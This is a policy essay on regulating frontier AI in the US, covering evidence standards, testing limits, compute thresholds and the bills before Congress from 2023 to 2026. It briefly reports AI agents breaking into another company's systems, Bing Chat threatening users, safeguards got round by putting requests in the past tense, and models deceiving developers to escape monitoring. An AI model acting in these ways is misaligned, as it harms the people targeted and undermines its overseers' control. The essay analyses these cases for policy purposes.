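Even a well-funded testing office with a determined sponsor needs a rule it can enforce. Somebody has to show that the danger justifies the rule, find a test that detects the danger, and define which models the rule covers. All three are hard for frontier AI, and a legislator who asks researchers for help may get conflicting answers.

### The evidence dilemma

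Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act on weak evidence may lock in a rule that is useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, partly because AI companies hold so much of it. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, but they publish only some of this. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they release.

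Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that policymakers struggle to pick out reliable findings from the many weak ones in the published research. Publications in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, to about 819,000 a year. AI conferences don't require researchers to register their predictions before an experiment, and failed experiments are rarely published. But the paper doesn't measure how many AI findings fail when another team checks them, so the size of the problem is unclear.

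In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level. Supporters of austerity in Europe used the finding to argue for spending cuts. When other researchers tried to reproduce it, they found missing data, calculation errors and no consistent pattern across countries. A rule based on one striking test of one AI model could go wrong in the same way.

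### How strong the evidence should be

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risk. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Officials can act on an estimate of marginal risk more easily than on a general warning, because it helps them judge whether restricting AI would remove the danger or whether people could still cause the same harm with other tools.

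*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to biological weapons. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that within an hour, chatbots could suggest potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They suggested that inspecting laboratories and checking pathogen suppliers might do more to prevent an attack than restricting chatbots.

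That assessment was soon outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would do so, but a legislator who had considered the matter settled in 2024 would have had to reopen it a year later.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that industries have a history of protecting themselves by demanding strong proof. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies promoted doubts about the science and said that governments should wait for more evidence. S. J. Green, who helped with the tobacco campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

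Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence is lopsided. Researchers study what they can measure, and technology companies fund much of the research. Companies can also keep embarrassing lessons to themselves. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Past success can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

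Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't list. A note added in October 2024 says several authors have other affiliations but doesn't name them. The unlisted ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The historical cases are weaker support than they look, because Casper and colleagues chose dangers that turned out to be real. Guha and colleagues, by contrast, begin with a 2010 breakthrough in synthetic biology that led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would create deadly organisms at home. Those disasters have not happened so far. Neither paper attempts a fairer test, which would list many technologies that experts had warned about and count how often the warnings proved right.

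The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a developer can do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how the developer works, and often requires it to record or disclose something, as nutrition labeling rules do. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

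They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government AI institute. Several jurisdictions have since added transparency and incident-reporting rules, but Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to know how useful these are.

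The two camps disagree less than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, although it didn't say what regulators should do about them. A legislator could therefore support a reporting law without deciding who is right about the size of the risk.

Somebody still has to interpret the reports, but Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for AI scientists to reach a common view on policy questions. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, could learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors discuss a question at length and use standard terms to express uncertainty where they can't agree. A similar process would help a staffer who has heard opposite claims from two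 professors. But the climate panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, so AI scientists would need a much faster process.

### When it pays to wait

A simple calculation can show what the disagreement is about. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a share r of a possible harm H. The risk is real with probability p. If it is real and lawmakers wait, they get proof in time to act with probability q.

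If lawmakers act now, they pay for the rule whether or not the risk is real, so the average net benefit is prH − C. If they wait, they pay only when the risk is real and the proof comes in time, so the average net benefit is pq(rH − C). Acting now is therefore better if:

p(1 − q)rH > C(1 − pq)

The left side is the expected preventable harm from proof coming too late, and the right side is the cost lawmakers should expect to save by waiting.

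Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 100, C is 1, r is 0.3 and there is a 10% chance that the risk is real. If q is 0.5, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.95, so lawmakers should act now. If q is 0.8, the left side falls to 0.6 and the right side to 0.92, so they should wait. The answer changes from acting to waiting when q rises above about 0.69.

The table gives the average net benefit of each choice for people with different views of the risk.

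| Chance that the risk is real | Act now | Wait, if q is 0.5 | Wait, if q is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.32 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 2.90 | 4.64 |

Suppose a reporting duty would raise q from 0.5 to 0.8. The sceptic in the first row would have waited anyway and gains about 0.4. The person in the second row switches from acting to waiting and gains about 0.3. Both should support the duty if its downsides total less than 0.3.

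The most worried person, in the last row, would still prefer to act now and gains nothing from the duty if a strong rule can pass. If there aren't enough votes for one, that person has to wait like everyone else, and the duty is worth about 1.7 to them. This may be the best argument for offering a reporting law to people who disagree about the danger.

The calculation assumes that lawmakers act as soon as they have proof, which is optimistic given the number of veto points in Congress. If q is 0.8 but Congress would respond to proof only 60% of the time, the chance of acting in time is 0.48, and acting now is again the better choice in the second row. A reporting duty also raises q only if somebody reads the reports, and the American testing centre already has more tasks than it can fund.

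The calculation also treats the early rule and the later one as equally good. Lawmakers who wait might design a better rule, or they might find that the harm has already begun. The calculation also leaves out how hard it is to remove a bad rule, the chance that apparent proof is wrong, and the possibility that the people who pay for the rule may not be the people it protects.

Nobody knows the true values of p and H for a catastrophe caused by AI. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating such probabilities isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to learn from. The choice of H can also decide the result. If H is 1,000 instead of 100, acting now is better in the second row until q reaches about 0.97. People who imagine different disasters will therefore keep disagreeing about whether to wait, even if they agree on everything else.

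### Turning test results into pass marks

If Congress banned the release of any model that would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, an agency would have to choose a test, a procedure for running it and a score that counts as a failure.

A test might measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues describe a study by Ren and colleagues that examined benchmarks (standard tests) for whether AI models are harmless and found that many mostly reflected a model's general capability. A model can also sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly through a shortcut, without having the skill being tested. Testing directly for a dangerous skill may mean asking the model to do part of the dangerous task, which limits what testers can safely try.

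A model can also behave badly despite good benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable versions, so a pass mark on those benchmarks would not have separated the two groups.

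Results also depend on who runs the test. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. Their findings vary with the team's members and instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the same model passes. An agency could prevent this by fixing the procedure in advance, but the developer would then know what to train the model to pass.

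A model that passes every safety test can still fail many times a day in use. If it passes all of 3,000 independent tests, a standard statistical estimate puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.1%. At that limit, a model that handles ten million conversations a day would fail in about 10,000 of them. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for requests that testers didn't think of. Researchers have got past safeguards by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense.

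In older safety-critical industries, regulators can often require a numerical level of reliability. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists can't yet give such guarantees for AI. Companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable before they release a model, and there is no established way to check that decision. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, but these differ in which risks they cover and what triggers extra precautions. A legislature could require each company to follow its own framework, which would avoid the need for an official safety standard but let the company set its own.

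### What four kinds of rule would need

Guha and colleagues examined whether the United States had the technology and institutions to carry out four common proposals, setting political obstacles aside. The table summarises the main difficulties they found.

| Type of rule | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: developers report information about their models | Developers may be unable to collect some of the information | Officials need the expertise to check what companies tell them |
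| Registration: developers list certain models with an agency | The criteria for listing may not match the risk | There may be too many models, some developers may evade the rule, and agencies have to coordinate |
| Licensing: developers need permission to build or release certain models | One standard has to suit a model with many uses | An agency has to supervise developers and enforce the licences |
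| Auditing: an auditor checks a system against set requirements | Experts don't agree on uniform criteria | Auditors need to stay independent of the companies they check |

Licensing needs the most preparation. Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, says that a new agency and standards for testing models before release would take months or years to set up. Licensing has since become even harder for political reasons. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump's June 2026 order explicitly states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

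The categories also overlap. If the government has to review an audit before a company may release a model, the audit works like a licence. A legislator who proposes "independent audits" in that form could be surprised to face all the opposition to licensing.

New York City had trouble requiring an audit before people agreed on what it should contain. The city passed a law on bias audits for hiring software and planned to enforce it from January 2023, but delayed enforcement twice because so many people had comments and questions about the requirements. The final rule, issued in April 2023, specified which figures auditors had to calculate, including one that compares how often the software selects people from different groups, but people still disagreed about what parts of the rule meant. Auditors of frontier models have a harder job, because no similar formula exists for measuring how much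 a model would help someone build a weapon.

Financial auditors can rely on one set of standards for what companies report and another for how to check it. These standards took a long time to develop. Companies had financial audits from the mid-nineteenth century, but American accounting wasn't standardised until after the stock market crash of 1929. Fingerprint technology also developed slowly. NIST and the FBI began researching automated matching in 1967, but the United States didn't collect ten fingerprints at all its airports and visa offices until 2008.

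International standards bodies have worked on AI since 2017. The EU's AI Act depends on European bodies to write many of its detailed standards, and they have fallen behind schedule. Sending one engineer to standards meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, according to an estimate that Guha and colleagues cite, so large companies will be able to influence the standards much more easily than small ones or charities.

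Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, catalogued the tools that governments and auditors would need. The unsolved problems included how to give outsiders access to a model without exposing private data or trade secrets, and how to verify a developer's claims about it. They also noted that policymakers had taken up watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in AI-generated content, before anyone knew whether it would work well enough.

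Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most auditors still had only an ordinary customer's access. They also want a body to oversee auditors, which Guha and colleagues had already recommended in 2024.

Guha and colleagues were most optimistic about incident reporting, which needs relatively little technical or institutional capacity. Aviation, medicine and workplace safety agencies already use it, so lawmakers have examples to copy. They would have to define an incident, but not set a passing score for models. A company doesn't need to settle how dangerous a model is in general before reporting that its AI agents broke into another firm's computers.

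### How compute thresholds work

A reporting law still has to define who must report. AI laws commonly use a compute threshold, which imposes extra duties once a model's training has used more than a set amount of computation. That amount is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" (10^25 FLOP), but not the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order (10^26 FLOP).

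The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, so the government can ask for a risk assessment while there is still time to change the plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can train at this scale, each once or twice a year, so most companies have nothing to report.

Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a stopgap until governments can test for risk directly. They think mistakes matter little if the rule only requires registration, because at worst a company fills in an unnecessary form. A mistake would matter more if exceeding the threshold barred the company from releasing the model.

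### Why compute thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers use more computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, less time than many major laws take to pass. By the time a threshold meant for only the largest models takes effect, it could also cover models trained with a tenth as much compute as the largest new ones.

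The same threshold can also miss dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under the limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or use more compute during inference, when the finished model answers questions. For example, a model may try a problem many times or reason for longer before it answers. Ansari says that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24, which is well below the EU and old US thresholds, neither of which counted inference.

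*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute would get the same score as another model. The paper calls this measure imperfect, and it would be awkward to put into law. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but customers can choose how long a model works on each question, so a model could cross a legal threshold after release without the developer changing anything.

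Lawmakers could instead regulate how people use the finished models, for example through the cloud companies that run them. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict this use and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Some controls also fail once a user fine-tunes the model, and monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run doesn't. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was more pessimistic about the other two.

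Governments would also have to trust the numbers developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no regime had an independent technical way to confirm them. A developer could split its training between places with different reporting rules, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers.

Experts don't agree on what the number should be either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them give figures for the limit above which they would ban training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Some variation makes sense because the proposals have different aims, but a staffer who asked for the scientifically correct threshold would not get one.

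### Revenue, size and capability

A law could use the developer's revenue instead. Existing laws do this, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a US record-keeping rule that exempts businesses earning less than $500,000 a year. Officials can check revenue from a company's accounts, and the limit protects small firms from paperwork they can't afford. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so the law could exempt a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no sales, yet cover a large retailer with a harmless one.

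A rule that counts a developer's staff or research spending would cover the rich start-up but miss a small team that modifies a powerful model someone else has released. A company could also avoid the rule by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, unless the law counts the whole corporate group.

The most direct trigger for a safety rule is what a model can do. This trigger fits the rule's purpose best, but it depends on the same unreliable tests that make pass marks hard to set. It can also discourage honest testing, because a developer that looks hard for dangerous abilities is more likely to find one and face extra duties. Defining the trigger by comparison with a familiar model works only for a while. "More capable than GPT-4", an example from Guha and colleagues, described very few models in 2024 but describes a great many now.

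Lawmakers can combine triggers, for instance by using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which ones need stronger safeguards. Ansari also sees compute as a first screen, but thinks it isn't enough on its own to regulate what happens after training. A law that applies only when both compute and revenue are high spares more small companies than one that applies when either is high, but it also misses more dangerous models.

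Whatever the trigger, the law has to settle when an updated model counts as a new one. A company may put off fixing a security flaw if every update requires a new audit. But if updates never require one, it could get a weak model approved and then make it more capable.

Congress could avoid some of this by writing the purpose of the rule into law and letting an agency update the numbers. That would work only if the agency had the experts to set those numbers. Guha and colleagues also warn that it is uncertain how American administrative law would treat delegating such decisions. But if Congress required "frontier" models to be "safe" and gave no agency the power to define those words, companies would have to decide for themselves whether the law applied to them.

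## AI safety bills in the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

Several bills before Congress already specify which models they cover and which agency would enforce the rules, so they are a useful test of political limits. By September 2026 the bills had sponsors from both parties, their supporters could point to a serious incident, and OpenAI had publicly backed mandatory rules. Congress had still not passed any of the bills into law by early December 2026.

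### Early bills and the fight over state laws

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, held private meetings on AI called the AI Insight Forums. They led to a 2024 "roadmap" of priorities that covered innovation, national security and jobs (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the decision to meet in private a consequential mistake. Open hearings might have shown earlier where senators disagreed, though nobody can tell whether they would have produced a law.

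Four senators from both parties wanted the roadmap to address catastrophes. In May 2024 they asked Schumer's group for a permanent framework on extreme risks, including biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Inside Cybersecurity's *Key senators issue bipartisan call for Schumer’s AI working group* (2024)).

Even modest bills stalled, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the federal testing centre into law. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and more than 45 technology organisations called for the centre to become permanent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech leaders, AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute*. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2026 (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026).

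A bill on sexually explicit deepfakes did better, passing the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). It would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share the images. It probably helped that victims already exist and can describe what happened to them, and that the bill puts no new duty on the companies that train frontier models.

The main Republican effort on AI in 2025 was preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority and so needed no Democratic votes. Negotiators tried cutting the moratorium to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The vote shows that few senators were willing to defend a moratorium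 that offered no federal rules in return, though some may have joined the winning side only once the result was clear, as senators often do.

Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill later in 2025, but Republican leaders dropped the measure from that too. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so full preemption still required Congress to act.

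### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Unlike the moratorium, it would pair this limit on states with new federal safety duties for developers. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as layoffs and free speech.

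Its rules for frontier AI largely follow laws that some states had already passed. They cover developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for the largest companies. Future of Privacy Forum sets out the main ones:

- The largest developers would publish a framework that explains how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and decide when to use a model internally.
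- Every covered developer would publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents to the federal testing centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- The largest developers would hire a licensed outside auditor within a year, and again every six months, to check whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate.

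Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The commerce secretary could write more detailed rules. From 2028, the testing centre's director would recommend every year whether to update the key definitions.

The draft specifies several details that a demand for "independent audits" alone leaves open. It would set up a federal system to license auditors and require companies to give them unredacted documents. But developers would choose their own auditors, which could make them reluctant to upset clients. The draft would also give more work to a testing centre that can't afford its existing tasks.

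Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader than those in the state laws because an incident wouldn't have to cause actual harm. But unlike those laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. Many safety researchers would rank such cases among the most serious.

Preemption attracted the most opposition. The draft would block any state law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but not general laws or laws about how people use a model after its release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois most. It also thinks some cases would be hard to classify. A rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a rule that forces the company to retrain the model might not.

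House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Legal researchers at LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. They wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

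This opposition makes sense in Tsebelis's terms. State laws already covered much of the same ground as the draft, so people who wanted strict rules would still have many of them if it failed. The draft would add national audits but stop the states from going further for three years. Every new state law therefore makes a federal bill with preemption less attractive to people who want strict rules and more attractive to the companies.

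On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It kept the audits and incident reports. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road". Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

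### The effect of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had already published most of its ideas in June, so the bill was not simply a response to the break-in.

The break-in's clearest political effects were an inquiry and a new argument for an earlier bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and sent 16 questions to answer by 1 October. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Hawley called the test that led to the attack "reckless".

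Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. They wrote to the leaders that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had introduced the bill in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. Kingdon describes this pattern, in which the proposal is ready before the event that draws attention to it.

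The most serious negotiations began only in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also shared their fears publicly. Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were soon working on a joint bill. People who knew about the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive.

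So an insider's warning may have done more to start negotiations than an actual attack two months earlier. But their effects are hard to separate, because Coxon's warning might have sounded far-fetched if AI agents had not just broken into another company. The timing may also have mattered, since Congress normally does little in August.

Solender suggests that the parties still cooperate in crises, and cites the 2021 and 2022 laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, which followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. These laws are weak evidence that an AI incident would lead to an AI law. Infrastructure spending does little to prevent pandemics or riots, so the examples may show only that a crisis makes members more willing to make deals.

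Proposals multiplied in September. By mid-month, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Another Senate measure would have required certain AI companies to disclose more, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

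John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to avoid the usual process by asking the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which takes almost no floor time but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would require an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and unlikely in the weeks after them.

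In October, Maria Cantwell published her framework for testing frontier models. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). With so many alternatives, a member could support AI safety in general without committing to any bill that might pass.

### What the main proposals would do

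Four proposals had sponsors from both parties and dealt directly with frontier AI. The first three rows of the table come mainly from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (15 September 2026). The details of the Thune-Klobuchar bill come mostly from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters during the talks, so its sponsors may have changed them since.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would enforce it | Latest reported status |
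|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan | Public safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, with three years of preemption | Commerce Department | Introduced in the House on 23 July; without enough support to advance on 15 September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | A federal programme to test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control | Energy Department | Sponsors were asking for a vote on 15 September |
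| Lieu-Moran | A kill switch in powerful frontier models | Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown | Ted Lieu was seeking support on 15 September |
| Thune-Klobuchar | Developers of the most powerful models would assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm | Commerce secretary, with a role for federal courts | Still under negotiation on 19 September; Thune was working on a bill in October |

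The Thune-Klobuchar talks centred on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Courts would also have a role (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft was still under negotiation a few days later (KFGO, *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill*, 2026).

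A power to block models goes further than any of the main duties in the June draft. Its presence in talks led by two senior Republicans is surprising, and suggests that the word "require" is less of an obstacle for some Republicans than it first appears. A duty of care also means that Congress does not have to write technical standards into law, but a developer might not know what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge decides.

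The proposals assign the work to three different departments. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department in charge so that the work would happen "out in the open" rather than inside the national security agencies. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally, and he wanted a firmer process. The choice of department also affects which committees handle a bill, so combining the proposals would require more committee chairs to agree.

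The two kill-switch bills differ over who would decide to use the switch. Kennedy's bill leaves that to the company, while the bill from Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would let the government order a shutdown. Companies would find Kennedy's bill easier to accept, but it would be little help if a company wanted to keep a dangerous model running. Neither bill would do much about a stolen copy.

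### Who objected, and why

President Trump was probably the largest obstacle. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He argued that strict regulation could bankrupt the industry, and said China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way. He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

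That last claim has some support. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide within hours. It restored them gradually after talks with the administration (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*). No bill in the table would give the government a much more drastic power than the one it used in June.

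The objection to relying on such powers is that nobody outside the administration knows when it will use them. Five Democratic senators complained in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). An order to block a model is also a poor substitute for testing, because without tests officials may not know which model to block.

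Trump may be more flexible than his posts suggest. Thune told Axios that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune had already said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He had a reason to sound hopeful because he was trying to build support for his own bill, but he also talks to the president more than most people do.

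Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought AI companies should handle the problem themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that they could slow down if they wanted to. He warned that a moratorium on AI development would cause America to lose its lead over China.

None of the four proposals in the table is a moratorium, so Johnson's warning applies more to Sanders than to Obernolte and Trahan. The China argument is stronger against bills that would delay new models for longer. Publishing a safety framework would cause almost no delay, but a government power to block a release could cause a long one, especially if a small testing office had to examine every model first. Supporters could answer the argument better if they estimated the delay from each provision, but none of the sponsors seems to have done so publicly.

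Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's "hoax" claim but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, and then Congress "could codify some of them". He objected more to Congress acting first than to regulation itself. His approach would also let the companies decide how strict the first draft is.

Other senators cited a lack of time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal close enough to get a vote, and pointed to the short session and other priorities. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. Floor time is scarce, but party leaders decide how to use it. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, even though Coxon's warning was in the news. That suggests AI was not a priority for most of them.

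In the Commerce Committee, Cruz was considering a markup of AI bills but asked whether the two parties could agree. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch approach and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She might therefore accept preemption in exchange for a strong enough standard, and so might other Democrats. The House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although some of his members disliked the preemption clause.

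These obstacles were all present in September, so the record can't show which was decisive. Johnson might have found time for a bill if Trump had supported it, and Trump might have been easier to persuade if the committee had agreed on one.

### Lobbying and election money

Both sides have spent heavily in the dispute over whether states should be free to regulate AI, which Forbes described in late 2025 as a $150 million fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports state laws and gets money from donors who care about AI safety. Some of these donors are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

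Much of the money goes into super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give to candidates. Leading the Future, which prefers light national rules to differing state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is not a single lobby, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

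The companies also lobby directly. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that wants a national law may also want to shape it, or to escape stricter state laws. But an office that was reluctant to upset OpenAI could now support a safety bill without fearing that the company would oppose such legislation in principle.

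Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that any of this helps the public. He thinks technology executives write the rules for their own companies and pay for politicians' campaigns. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he said, quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

Massie's explanation fits the lack of a federal safety law, but it does not fit Congress's two refusals in 2025 to preempt state laws, since some of the richest people in the industry wanted preemption. The Senate staffers Carvão and colleagues interviewed thought that bills rarely pass when major companies oppose them. The events of September 2026 suggest that support from one major company is not enough to pass a bill.

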